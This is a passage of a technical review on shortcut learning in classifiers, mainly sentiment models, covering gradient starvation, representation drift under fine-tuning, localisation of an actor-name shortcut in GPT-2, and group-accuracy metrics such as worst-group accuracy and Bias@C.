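The amount of data matters as well, which the 2020 experiments did not bring out. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed cost for the rule itself and a cost per example for whatever the rule fails to predict. A learner should drop the shortcut for the genuine rule once the number of examples exceeds

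(extra bits to describe the genuine rule) / (bits it saves per example).

As an invented example, if the genuine rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per review, the model should switch to the genuine rule at 5,000 reviews. Experiments tested this idea on images of digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label. Across the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was a noisier cue. When a spurious concept always agrees with the label, the genuine rule saves no bits, so no amount of data causes the switch.

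More data can also make a network rely more on a shortcut. In a second set of experiments, the images carried watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. The networks relied on the shape of the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but on the watermarks when they had more. A topic that reviewers mention in hundreds of ways may be more like the watermarks than the colours.

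It is hard to say whether sentiment or topic is simpler for a language model. Pre-training exposes the model to both, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes complex but genuine features easier to learn. Their theory gives a reason to expect less simplicity bias in fine-tuned language models, but they trained their networks from scratch on images and did not measure the size of this effect in language models.

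### Gradient starvation

Each review's pull on a weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Once the concept alone is enough to fit a review, this probability is close to zero, and the model learns little about sentiment from that review. If v reaches 3 while u is still near zero, the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 5% on every review that fits the correlation, down from 50% at the start. Those reviews then pull on u with a tenth of their original strength.

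*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where one feature appears more often than another and the network learns the rarer one more slowly as a result. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks with two labels and two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn features of meaning more slowly than features of syntax.

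Starvation can be partial. In the toy model with a concept that always agrees, v grows without limit while u tends towards 0.87, exactly half of the 1.73 it would reach without the concept. The model still holds information about sentiment, but the concept outweighs it.

*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the square of the output score. This stops the score from growing through one feature alone, and in the paper's experiments it led networks to use more of the available features. But a method that balances features doesn't take into account which of them the developer wanted, and this one wouldn't help in the toy model. With a concept that always agrees, the penalised loss is lowest when every review gets an equally strong score for its correct label, which requires u to be zero.

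One demonstration in the paper shows that a few awkward examples can affect which features a network uses. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points using both of their coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network relied on only one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not make it use the other.

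### A few counterexamples

If 1% of reviews break the correlation, the best weight for the concept in the toy model falls from infinity to 4.60. That is still far more than 1.73, so the model continues to get the counterexamples wrong. Based on the concept alone, the model gives the wrong label a 99% probability on a counterexample and 1% on a review that fits the correlation, so one counterexample influences training as much as 99 ordinary reviews. A network that can represent more than two votes can respond by learning a better rule or by memorising the exceptions.

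Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that counterexamples in the training data explained much of the robustness of pre-trained models. Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training pairs that share most of their words usually have the label "follows", and only 727 of about 393,000 pairs are clear counterexamples. On a test made of such exceptions, BERT trained from scratch scored 50%, which is chance, while pre-trained BERT scored 62.5% and a large pre-trained RoBERTa scored 77.1%. When Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of counterexamples from the training data, starting with the clearest, most of the pre-trained models fell to nearly chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

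Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on counterexamples kept rising until about the tenth pass. A developer who stops training when validation accuracy stops improving may therefore stop too early. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, fine-tuned a model a second time on only the examples it had never learned, or had learned and then forgotten. This improved its accuracy on data where the correlation failed.

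No fixed number of counterexamples is enough for every task. On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, Tu and colleagues found 247 counterexamples in the training data, and pre-training brought little or no improvement on the hard test. Those counterexamples depend on subtle differences in word order, and models needed thousands of examples to learn them. About 800 counterexamples were also too few in Yu and colleagues' source-string experiment, where the fine-tuned BERT still got most counterexamples in its test sets wrong. None of Tu and colleagues' tasks involved sentiment, so their figures are a poor guide to how many low-rated ambiance reviews a restaurant dataset would need.

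### How fine-tuning changed "book" and "movie"

Chew and colleagues studied how these forces on a language model's weights change its representation of words. They sampled 50,000 Amazon reviews for training and filtered them so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained model similar to BERT.

Such a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a token's neighbours are the tokens with similar representations. Chew and colleagues fed each word in the vocabulary to the model on its own, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the resulting representations.

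| Word | Some neighbours before | Some neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, baffled |
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, benefited |

Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" and "book" in the model's representations were loosely related to them in topic. Afterwards, "movie" was close to words of criticism and "book" to words of praise. The layer that makes the final prediction then has little basis for treating "movie" differently from "disappointing".

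To measure the change, they defined a spurious score for each word:

(1/K) Σ | f\*(neighbour i before) − f\*(neighbour i after) |

The sum runs over the K = 100 nearest neighbours, and f\* is the probability that a reference model trained on unfiltered reviews assigns to a positive label. A high score means the word's neighbours have changed from neutral to strongly positive or negative, or have switched between positive and negative. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after fine-tuning on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after fine-tuning on unfiltered ones.

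The score for "film" was only 0.03 in both cases. Although "film" was a close neighbour of "movie" before fine-tuning, the shortcut barely affected it, so the model seems to have learned about the word "movie" rather than the topic of films. This fits the training data, since reviews that praised a "film" could pass the filter. Zhou and colleagues found that when the correlation involves a whole concept, the concept's words move together.

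RoBERTa scored 95.7% on test reviews filtered like the training data, but only 53.3% on unfiltered test reviews that contain at least one of the two words. Chew and colleagues call the second figure robust accuracy. The unfiltered set includes both reviews that fit the correlation and counterexamples. If the two kinds were equally common and the model got all the reviews that fit the correlation right, it got fewer than 7% of the counterexamples right.

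When 80% or 90% of the reviews fit the pattern, "book" and "movie" still drifted apart and towards words of praise and criticism, more so at 90%. The drift also occurs in unfiltered data. In a standard set of film reviews, where 92% of the examples with "Spielberg" are positive, the name's neighbours changed from similar surnames to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". Chew and colleagues used the spurious score to search ordinary data for such words. Human annotators agreed that six of the top ten words in the film reviews were spurious, and five of the top ten in the Amazon reviews.

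### Limiting drift from the pre-trained model

If the problem is that words lose their original meaning, keeping the model close to its pre-trained state should reduce it. Chew and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, which they call NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language":

- freezing the language model and training only the final classification layer;
- adding a penalty when a token's representation moves away from its original direction;
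- adding a penalty on the squared change in each weight;
- freezing the language model and training a short series of artificial prompt vectors together with the classification layer.

| Training | Accuracy on filtered test reviews | Robust accuracy | Spurious score for "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 67.4 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 | 77.3 | 0 |
| Penalty on representations | 92.9 | 85.7 | 2.28 |
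| Penalty on weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 4.83 |
| Prompt vectors | 94.2 | 92.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 94.8 | 95.6 | 0.09 |

All four methods greatly raised robust accuracy, and none of them used a list of spurious words or any unfiltered reviews. The penalty on weights lowered accuracy on the filtered test by only 0.4 points. It preserves whatever the model learned about sentiment in pre-training because it pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values, whereas the ridge penalty that Bombari and Mondelli studied pulls them towards zero. Yu and colleagues later developed a related idea, in which the classifier uses both the pre-trained and fine-tuned representations of a review.

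These results are strong evidence that drift from the pre-trained model causes much of the reliance on the shortcut, because stronger penalties made the models considerably more robust. They are weaker evidence that the errors come specifically from "book" and "movie" moving towards opinion words.

Among the methods other than ordinary fine-tuning, the spurious score does not predict robust accuracy very well. The penalty on representations gave a lower score than the penalty on weights (2.28 against 4.83) but also a lower robust accuracy (85.7% against 91.3%). With the frozen model, the representation of "movie" could not shift, yet robust accuracy was still 12 points below accuracy on the filtered test. The classification layer must have used the two words' original representations. A shortcut can therefore form without misplaced representations, although they may make it much stronger.

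The methods also restrict everything the model might learn, not only the movement of "book" and "movie". A more direct test would hold those two words in place while the rest of the model trained freely, or move only them in a model that had learned no shortcut. Training times also differed, with six passes through the data for ordinary fine-tuning and the two penalties, 20 for the frozen model and 100 for the prompt vectors.

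Retraining only the last layer of the biased model on unfiltered data raised robust accuracy to 88.9%, so most of the information about sentiment had survived in the representations. A model that never saw the filtered data reached 95.6%, which suggests that the biased model's representations had suffered some lasting damage. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes the promotion of spurious features from the degradation of genuine ones. In the Amazon experiment, promotion seems to account for most of the drop in robust accuracy.

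### Locating a shortcut inside the model

Bansal and colleagues measured neuron activity in their experiment with relabelled film reviews. As more of the training labels followed the adjective, the activity of individual neurons in DistilBERT varied less from review to review, and pairs of neurons became more alike. The change was sharpest when every label followed the adjective, and it appeared mainly in the later layers. A developer can use this change as a sign that a model relies on something simple, but can't tell from it what the cue is.

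In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a shortcut through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They replaced actors' names in excerpts from IMDB film reviews so that one actor (the "good" actor) appeared only in positive training reviews and another (the "bad" actor) only in negative ones. Although about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained such a name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the bad actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the good actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the model misclassified every review in which the inserted name conflicted with the sentiment.

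The toy model helps explain how so few reviews can do this. At the first step, a name that appears in 0.3% of reviews has almost no correlation with the label across the whole dataset. But the best weight for the name depends on how reliably it goes with one label when it appears, not on how often it appears. Reliability also mattered in the experiment, where accuracy dropped by about 4 points when names appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those reviews fit the pattern.

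To find the parts of the model responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a review with the "bad" actor and again with a random name of the same length. They then repeated the first run with the output of one component swapped for its value from the second, and measured how far the scores of the two labels moved. Two kinds of component stood out:

- The first of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, adds information about the actor at the position of the name.
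- A few attention heads in the last layers, which copy information from one position to another, pick this up and push the final prediction towards one label.

The researchers call this a premature decision because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and information about the label is already present at the name, before the rest of the review.

They tested this account in two ways. Inserting only these components' "bad actor" signals into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. Switching off the late attention heads cut the average damage from misleading names from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. This intervention is more selective than any of the NFL methods, so it supports a more specific conclusion, that these heads carry most of the actor shortcut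 and are hardly needed for ordinary sentiment. The first test also shows that the account is incomplete, since 43% of the fall and 31% of the rise come through other routes.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends to other models. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) traces a name shortcut to particular layers and tokens in a different type of language model, but only for one model and on synthetic examples. In image classifiers, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that where a shortcut is located depends on the dataset and the architecture. Path patching is also harder to apply to a concept than to an actor. A researcher can swap one actor's name for another and leave the rest of the review unchanged. But a review may describe ambiance through candles, music and the view, so no single swap removes the topic while keeping the opinion.

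## What averaging accuracy over labels and groups reveals

Most researchers infer a shortcut from the model's accuracy on test reviews rather than looking for it inside the model. There are several ways to average accuracy, and the choice can change the result a lot. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 700 segments of data from 10 participants. A classifier got 85.7% of the segments right, but its average accuracy per participant was only 69.1%. The two figures differ only in how much weight each participant gets, so the classifier must have done better on the participants who contributed more segments.

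### Four formulas

Suppose n(y, c) test reviews have label y and concept status c, and the model classifies a share a(y, c) of them correctly. There are N reviews in total, n(y) with label y, and there are K labels and G groups.

- Overall accuracy = (1/N) Σ n(y, c) · a(y, c), summed over all groups.
- Per-class average accuracy = (1/K) Σ r(y), summed over the labels, where r(y) is the share of reviews with label y that the model gets right.
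- Group-balanced accuracy = (1/G) Σ a(y, c), summed over all groups.
- Worst-group accuracy = the smallest a(y, c).

Overall accuracy is the chance that the model is right about a test review picked at random. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a similar reading of the per-class average, which he calls macro recall: pick a label at random, then a review with that label. For group-balanced accuracy, one picks a group at random instead. (Anyone who looks up the group formulas in the survey by Ye and colleagues should know that they contain a misprint. They have a "not equal" sign where an equals sign belongs, so they literally count errors.)

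### A test set of 1,000 reviews

In an aligned test set, for example, 90% of the reviews might fit the training correlation. One model might use only the concept, labeling every review that mentions it positive and every other review negative. Another might rely partly on the concept, doing well on reviews that fit the correlation and noticeably worse on counterexamples.

| | Reviews | Concept-only model | Partly reliant model |
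|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, mentions the concept | 450 | 100% | 98% |
| Negative, mentions the concept | 50 | 0% | 60% |
| Positive, does not mention it | 50 | 0% | 70% |
| Negative, does not mention it | 450 | 100% | 96% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 90% | 93.8% |
| **Per-class average accuracy** | | 90% | 93.8% |
| **Group-balanced accuracy** | | 50% | 81% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 60% |

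The partly reliant model gets 441 + 30 + 35 + 432 = 938 of the 1,000 reviews right, or 93.8%. It is right on 476 of the 500 positive reviews (95.2%) and 462 of the 500 negative ones (92.4%), which again average 93.8%.

The per-class average does not show the problem with either model. A model that has learned nothing about sentiment still scores 90%, because 90% of the reviews within each label fit the correlation and averaging over labels doesn't change that share. Counterexamples get 10% of the weight in both the overall accuracy and the per-class average, but 50% in the group-balanced accuracy.

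Per-class averaging therefore corrects for unequal numbers of labels, but not for the correlation between the concept and the label. It exposes a shortcut only when the test set breaks that correlation. On a reversed set with 500 negative reviews that mention the concept and 500 positive reviews that don't, the concept-only model scores 0% and the partly reliant model scores 65%, whether one averages over reviews, labels or groups. Ye and colleagues list this kind of score separately as "bias-conflicting accuracy", the average over the groups that go against the correlation. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly concludes from theory that tests on changed data are reliable when the non-causal correlation is reversed or much weaker than in training.

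### What per-class averaging does guard against

Suppose a reversed set has 900 negative reviews that mention the concept and 100 positive reviews that don't. A model that answers "negative" regardless of the text scores 90% overall and would look very robust to the concept. Its accuracy is 100% on the negative reviews and 0% on the positive ones, so its per-class average is 50%.

The same is true of any model that ignores the text. If it gives label y with probability q(y), its expected accuracy on reviews with label y is also q(y). These probabilities add up to 1, so the average over K labels is 1/K. That is 50% for two labels and 20% for ratings from 0 to 4, however common each label is in the test set. Overall accuracy has no such fixed baseline, so it is hard to compare between test sets with different shares of positive reviews.

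Many papers report macro F1 for the same purpose, but it also depends on precision, the share of the model's "negative" (or "positive") answers that are correct. Opitz shows that macro F1 changes when the labels become more or less common, even if the model's accuracy on each label stays the same. Two formulas are also called macro F1, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

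Averaging accuracy over labels can reveal a shortcut if the counterexamples happen to share a rare label. For example, a model might call every food review positive and classify all other reviews correctly. If the test set has 900 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, and 50 of the negative ones mention food, the model's overall accuracy is 95%. But it gets only half of the negative reviews right, so its per-class average is 75%. If only 10 of the negative reviews had mentioned food, the per-class average would have been 95%. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) describes the same side effect in training data, where balancing the labels of an unbalanced dataset often improves the balance between groups too. This effect is unreliable because it depends on how the counterexamples are distributed across labels.

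### Downsampling to equal label counts

Researchers often balance a test set by discarding reviews at random until every label is equally common. In expectation, accuracy on the remaining reviews equals the average of the per-class accuracies on the full set.

To see why, let m be the number of reviews with the rarest label. The researcher keeps m reviews for each label, so a review with label y survives with probability m/n(y). Before downsampling, the model is right on n(y) · r(y) of the reviews with label y. The expected number of these that survive is

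n(y) · r(y) · m/n(y) = m · r(y).

The researcher always keeps Km reviews in total, so the expected accuracy is

Σ m · r(y) / (Km) = (1/K) Σ r(y),

which is the per-class average. If the researcher equalises the groups rather than the labels, the same argument gives group-balanced accuracy. Opitz gets the equivalent result without discarding anything, by scaling up the counts for rare labels until all labels have equal weight.

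Scaling is better in practice because it uses every review. With 900 negative reviews, 100 positive ones and 80% accuracy on each label, the per-class average has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the researcher cuts the negative reviews to 100, the standard error rises to about 2.8 points, and the result also depends on which ones are kept.

It follows that balancing the labels alone does nothing about the concept. In the 1,000-review set, the labels are already balanced, so there is nothing to discard. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by balancing the labels separately with and without the concept, and they report an accuracy for each part. For the partly reliant model, these would be 79% and 83% in expectation. With two labels, their mean is the group-balanced accuracy, 81%. (The same paper's Bias@C compares the group accuracies instead of averaging them, to measure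 which way a concept pushes the predictions.)

Zhou and colleagues call their two figures robust accuracy and cite Chew and colleagues as a precedent. But Chew and colleagues' score on unfiltered "book" and "movie" reviews depends on how many of those reviews are counterexamples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for worst-group accuracy, which is 60% for the partly reliant model. A reader comparing "robust accuracy" between papers could easily mistake a difference in definition for a difference between models.

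### Averaging over ratings on a reversed set

Wichers and colleagues average accuracy over the five ratings, but on a reversed set, where this average can show whether the model relies on the shortcut. If the reversal is complete, every review rated 0, 1 or 2 mentions ambiance and no review rated 3 or 4 does. All reviews with the same label then belong to the same concept group, so an average over labels is also an average over groups.

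The two groups don't get equal weight, though. Let L be the mean of the accuracies on ratings 0, 1 and 2, and H the mean of those on ratings 3 and 4. The per-class average is

(3L + 2H) / 5,

so the low-rated ambiance reviews outweigh the high-rated reviews without ambiance by 3 to 2. A model with L = 30% and H = 60% scores 42%, compared with 45% if both groups had equal weight. The difference is larger for a one-sided shortcut. A model that gives every ambiance review a high rating, but reads the others well enough to get 70% of them right, scores 28% instead of 35%.

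When the reversal is incomplete, each label contains reviews from both concept groups, and the label average depends on the proportion of each. With two labels, the partly reliant model scores 65% if every review is a counterexample, 68.2% if nine in ten are, and 81% if half are. So a label average on a reversed set is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how complete the reversal is.

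### Sampling error

Another set of test reviews would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a group of n reviews with accuracy a, it is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an average in which each group has weight w, it is

√( Σ w² · a(1 − a)/n ).

For the partly reliant model on the 1,000-review set, with the group sizes held fixed, the formula gives:

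| Measure | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.8% | 0.7 points |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 81% | 2.4 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 6.9 points |

The measures most sensitive to the shortcut are also the noisiest, because they depend on the rarest reviews. The 100 counterexamples account for almost 99% of the variance of the group-balanced accuracy. Quadrupling their number would cut its standard error by about half, while adding another thousand reviews that fit the correlation would barely reduce it.

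Sagawa and colleagues designed the Waterbirds test set to measure accuracy on rare groups more precisely. The dataset contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background, but in the test set half of each kind do. *ExMap* (2024) reports 642 images in each of the two smallest test groups. An ordinarily trained model had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the test set had kept the 95% split, it would have had only about 64 waterbirds on land, and the standard error would have been about 6 points.

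A balanced test set can also be used to estimate average accuracy on skewed data. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which gave an average of 97.0%. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds, 64.9%, but an average of 90.7%. Different weights could explain much of that gap, so both "average accuracy" and "robust accuracy" need definitions.

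Adding a complaint about the candles to a review is harder than pasting a duck onto a forest background. Experimenters can instead reserve more of the data for testing. Sagawa and colleagues did this with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. They replaced a split that held out about 5% of the pairs each for validation and testing with one that held out 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

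Training accuracy is no substitute for test accuracy on each group, even when the training set has plenty of counterexamples. In the same experiments, models trained for a long time correctly classified at least 99.9% of every training group, yet their worst-group test accuracy was between 41% and 66%. They had fitted the rare training examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

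#### Small groups and related reviews

The usual standard error formula is unreliable for small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. The concept-only model gets 0 of 50 reviews right in its worst groups, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 50 reviews can't establish the accuracy exactly. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing subgroups, uses the Wilson interval for accuracies. That interval runs from 0% to about 7% for these groups, and from 46% to 72% for the partly reliant model's 30 out of 50. In simulations with subgroups of patients, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% of the time for groups of 200. By that standard, groups of 50 are probably acceptable unless the accuracy is close to 0% or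 100%.

All of these formulas assume that the reviews are independent. CEBaB's edited texts are not, because a model that misclassifies one version of a review will probably misclassify other versions. *Performance metrics in machine learning* gives an example with 700 segments from only 10 people. If the segments were independent, the 95% interval for the accuracy of 85.7% would extend about 2.6 points each way. An interval that accounts for the segments coming from the same 10 people runs from 67.7% to 91.6%. For CEBaB, the corresponding method resamples whole families of edited reviews rather than single texts.

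Another statistical problem with worst-group accuracy is that the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups, with 50 test reviews per group. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 74% on average, so the model will appear to have a weak group when it has none. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) calculates an interval for the worst group by resampling the test set 1,000 times and identifying the worst group again each time. This accounts for the uncertainty about which group is worst, but it doesn't remove the downward bias.

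### Average or worst group?

Most users of a classifier want to know how often it will be right. If their reviews resemble the test set, overall accuracy estimates this with the smallest error of the four measures. On this view, a shortcut that works 90% of the time is useful information, and it makes little sense to judge a model by a group that makes up 5% of the data.

The strength of this argument depends on how stable the correlation is. Compare the partly reliant model with one that gets 88% right in every group. If a share q of future reviews fits the correlation, evenly divided between the labels, the partly reliant model's accuracy is

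97q + 65(1 − q),

which exceeds 88% when q is above about 72%. A developer who is confident that q will stay near 90% should prefer the partly reliant model if only the number of errors matters. A developer who expects to use the model on reviews from another website may have no idea what q will be. Comparing the models by group-balanced accuracy amounts to assuming that q is 50%, which is a convenient assumption but rarely one with any evidence behind it.

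Sagawa and colleagues, whose paper made worst-group accuracy the standard measure in this field, avoid assuming any particular mix. They suppose that the test data could be any mixture of the known groups. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when all of the data come from that group. In symbols, if the shares q(g) can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1,

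minimum over all q of Σ q(g) · a(g) = minimum over g of a(g).

Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy for any mix of the groups. Fairness is another reason to report it, since a model with high average accuracy can still consistently fail on the same kind of case. For example, a restaurant with ugly decor might find that nearly all of its negative reviews mention ambiance. The partly reliant model would misclassify 40% of those reviews, despite its average accuracy of 93.8%.

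Raising the worst group's accuracy often makes another metric worse. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on the worst group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 91.4%, and average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Ye and colleagues call this tradeoff "irreconcilable" and ask whether worst-group accuracy is a good objective. That word seems too strong, because *Change is Hard* (2023), a large comparison of methods, cites studies in which models with better average accuracy also tended to have better worst-group accuracy. The comparison did find that worst-group accuracy consistently conflicts with worst-case precision.

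That conflict can arise in the 1,000-review set. Suppose the developer makes the partly reliant model more likely to predict "negative" when a review mentions the concept. Its accuracy on negative reviews with the concept rises from 60% to 90%, and its accuracy on positive reviews with the concept falls from 98% to 88%. Worst-group accuracy improves from 60% to 70%, because the positive reviews without the concept are now the worst group. But the number of concept reviews flagged as negative rises from 39 to 99, and the number flagged wrongly rises from 9 to 54. Someone who has to respond to every flagged review might well prefer the old model.

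#### What a low worst-group score can mean

A low worst-group accuracy, like a low score on a reversed set, can come from a model that is simply bad at judging sentiment. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) attributes part of a simplified classifier's worst-group error to dependence on the spurious feature and another part to weakness on the genuine one. The accuracy gap between groups is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the lowest score, unless some groups are harder to classify than others.

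Wrong labels in the test data can also produce a gap. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that even Waterbirds contains mislabelled images. Rare groups are affected most, because even a small fraction of a much larger group, if mislabelled into a rare one, can make up a large share of it. If 2% of the labels in the 1,000-review set are wrong, about 9 of the 450 positive reviews with the concept will be labelled negative, and about 1 of the 50 negative ones will be labelled positive. The group of "negative" concept reviews then has 58 members, 9 of which are really positive. A perfect model would score 98% overall but only 84% on that group, and an experimenter could easily mistake the difference for evidence of a shortcut. Checking the labels of a hundred counterexamples by hand takes an afternoon and seems well worth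 doing before drawing conclusions from them.

The guarantee for every mix of groups also assumes that each group's contents stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested models after changing the make-up of the minority group, such as the species of bird in it. One method had slightly outscored the paper's own on the original data, but it lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy after the change. Negative ambiance reviews could change in the same way, from complaints about loud music on one website to faded carpets on another.

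No single average suits all of these purposes, but a paper can easily report the accuracy and size of every group. With two labels and one concept, that is only eight numbers, and readers can use them to compute any of the four measures or the accuracy for whatever mix of groups they expect.

### Criticism of group benchmarks

Researchers still mostly compare methods by worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses it as the main measure and also reports average accuracy. Much of the recent criticism concerns the test sets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. It proposes three conditions for a valid benchmark: ordinary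 training does noticeably worse on some groups, different methods get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty rank the methods similarly.

By difficulty, they mean the difficulty that the spurious correlation causes. They measure it by training one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then computing

K = log( P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model) ).

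A high K means that discouraging the shortcut makes the worst group much easier to predict. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.15 for MultiNLI, where the reweighted model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. MultiNLI also failed the third condition, so its low worst-group accuracy may reflect hard sentence pairs more than reliance on words like "never". But Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training raised that accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, so the groups must have some relevance. None of the eight established benchmarks that Bell and colleagues examined is a sentiment dataset, and it is unclear how a set of filtered restaurant reviews would score.

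Another criticism is that many robustness tests barely disturb the spurious correlation. On popular benchmarks with changed test data, models that score higher on data like the training set usually score higher on the changed data too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this strong link is a sign of a bad test. If relying on a shortcut lowered accuracy on the changed data, some models would score well on the original kind of data and badly on the changed data because of that shortcut. For instance, the partly reliant model scores higher than the 88% model on the aligned set (93.8% against 88%) but lower on the reversed set (65% against 88%).

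A test set's average accuracy can hide such cases even when the set contains them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the changed test data of widely used benchmarks for subsets where higher accuracy on ordinary data predicts lower accuracy on the subset. They found coherent subsets of this kind, some making up more than half of the test set. The average hides these subsets just as it hides the 100 counterexamples among 900 other reviews in the 1,000-review set, but nobody had marked the benchmark groups in advance.

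Group benchmarks need each example to be marked with its group. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that they cover few correlations and narrow tasks, with the groups known beforehand. A model could have equal accuracy in all four ambiance groups and still rely on review length. Adding more features to the groups soon leaves too few examples in each. Five binary features and two labels make 64 groups, or about 16 reviews per group in a test set of 1,000. At 80% accuracy, each group would have a standard error of about 10 points. *meval* lets the user set a minimum group size and ignores smaller groups, which keeps the estimates usable but can exclude the rare combinations where a shortcut harms accuracy most.

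## Comparing accuracy on reviews with and without a concept

Each group's accuracy shows where a model fails. To measure which way a concept pushes the predictions, Zhou and colleagues combine the group accuracies into one score, Bias@C. They assume that if a model doesn't use a concept as a shortcut, it should be equally accurate on reviews with the same true label whether or not they mention the concept.

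### Deriving the score

For each label i, let

Δ(i) = accuracy on reviews with label i that mention the concept − accuracy on reviews with label i that don't.

Under the premise, every Δ(i) is zero. If the model has instead learned that the concept goes with label 1, a mention helps it on reviews with label 1 and hurts it on reviews with label 0. Δ(1) is then positive and Δ(0) negative. With two labels, the score is

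Bias@C = Δ(1) − Δ(0).

A positive score means mentioning the concept pushes the model towards positive predictions, and a negative score means the reverse. When there are only two labels, the model gets a negative review wrong by calling it positive. So −Δ(0) is the rise in positive predictions among negative reviews, Δ(1) is the same rise among positive reviews, and Bias@C is the sum of the two.

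With more labels, Bias@C is the average of Δ(i) − Δ(j) over all pairs in which i is the higher label. For ratings from 0 to 4 there are ten pairs, and the average simplifies to

0.4 · (Δ(4) − Δ(0)) + 0.2 · (Δ(3) − Δ(1)).

The middle rating drops out. The largest possible score is 120 points, compared with 200 for two labels, so scores from the two kinds of dataset are not directly comparable. (Zhou and colleagues also describe their measure as a comparison of positive and negative groups, which leaves some doubt about which version they used for five ratings.)

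### How opposite errors cancel

The partly reliant model from the 1,000-review example has accuracies of 98% and 60% on positive and negative reviews that mention the concept, and 70% and 96% on those that don't. This gives

Δ(1) = 98 − 70 = 28,

Δ(0) = 60 − 96 = −36,

Bias@C = 28 − (−36) = 64 points.

Balanced accuracy, by contrast, is 79% with the concept and 83% without it, a difference of only 4 points. This difference is (Δ(1) + Δ(0))/2, the average of the two effects, whereas Bias@C subtracts one from the other. In reviews with the concept, the shortcut makes the model better at recognising praise and worse at recognising complaints, so the two effects mostly cancel in the average.

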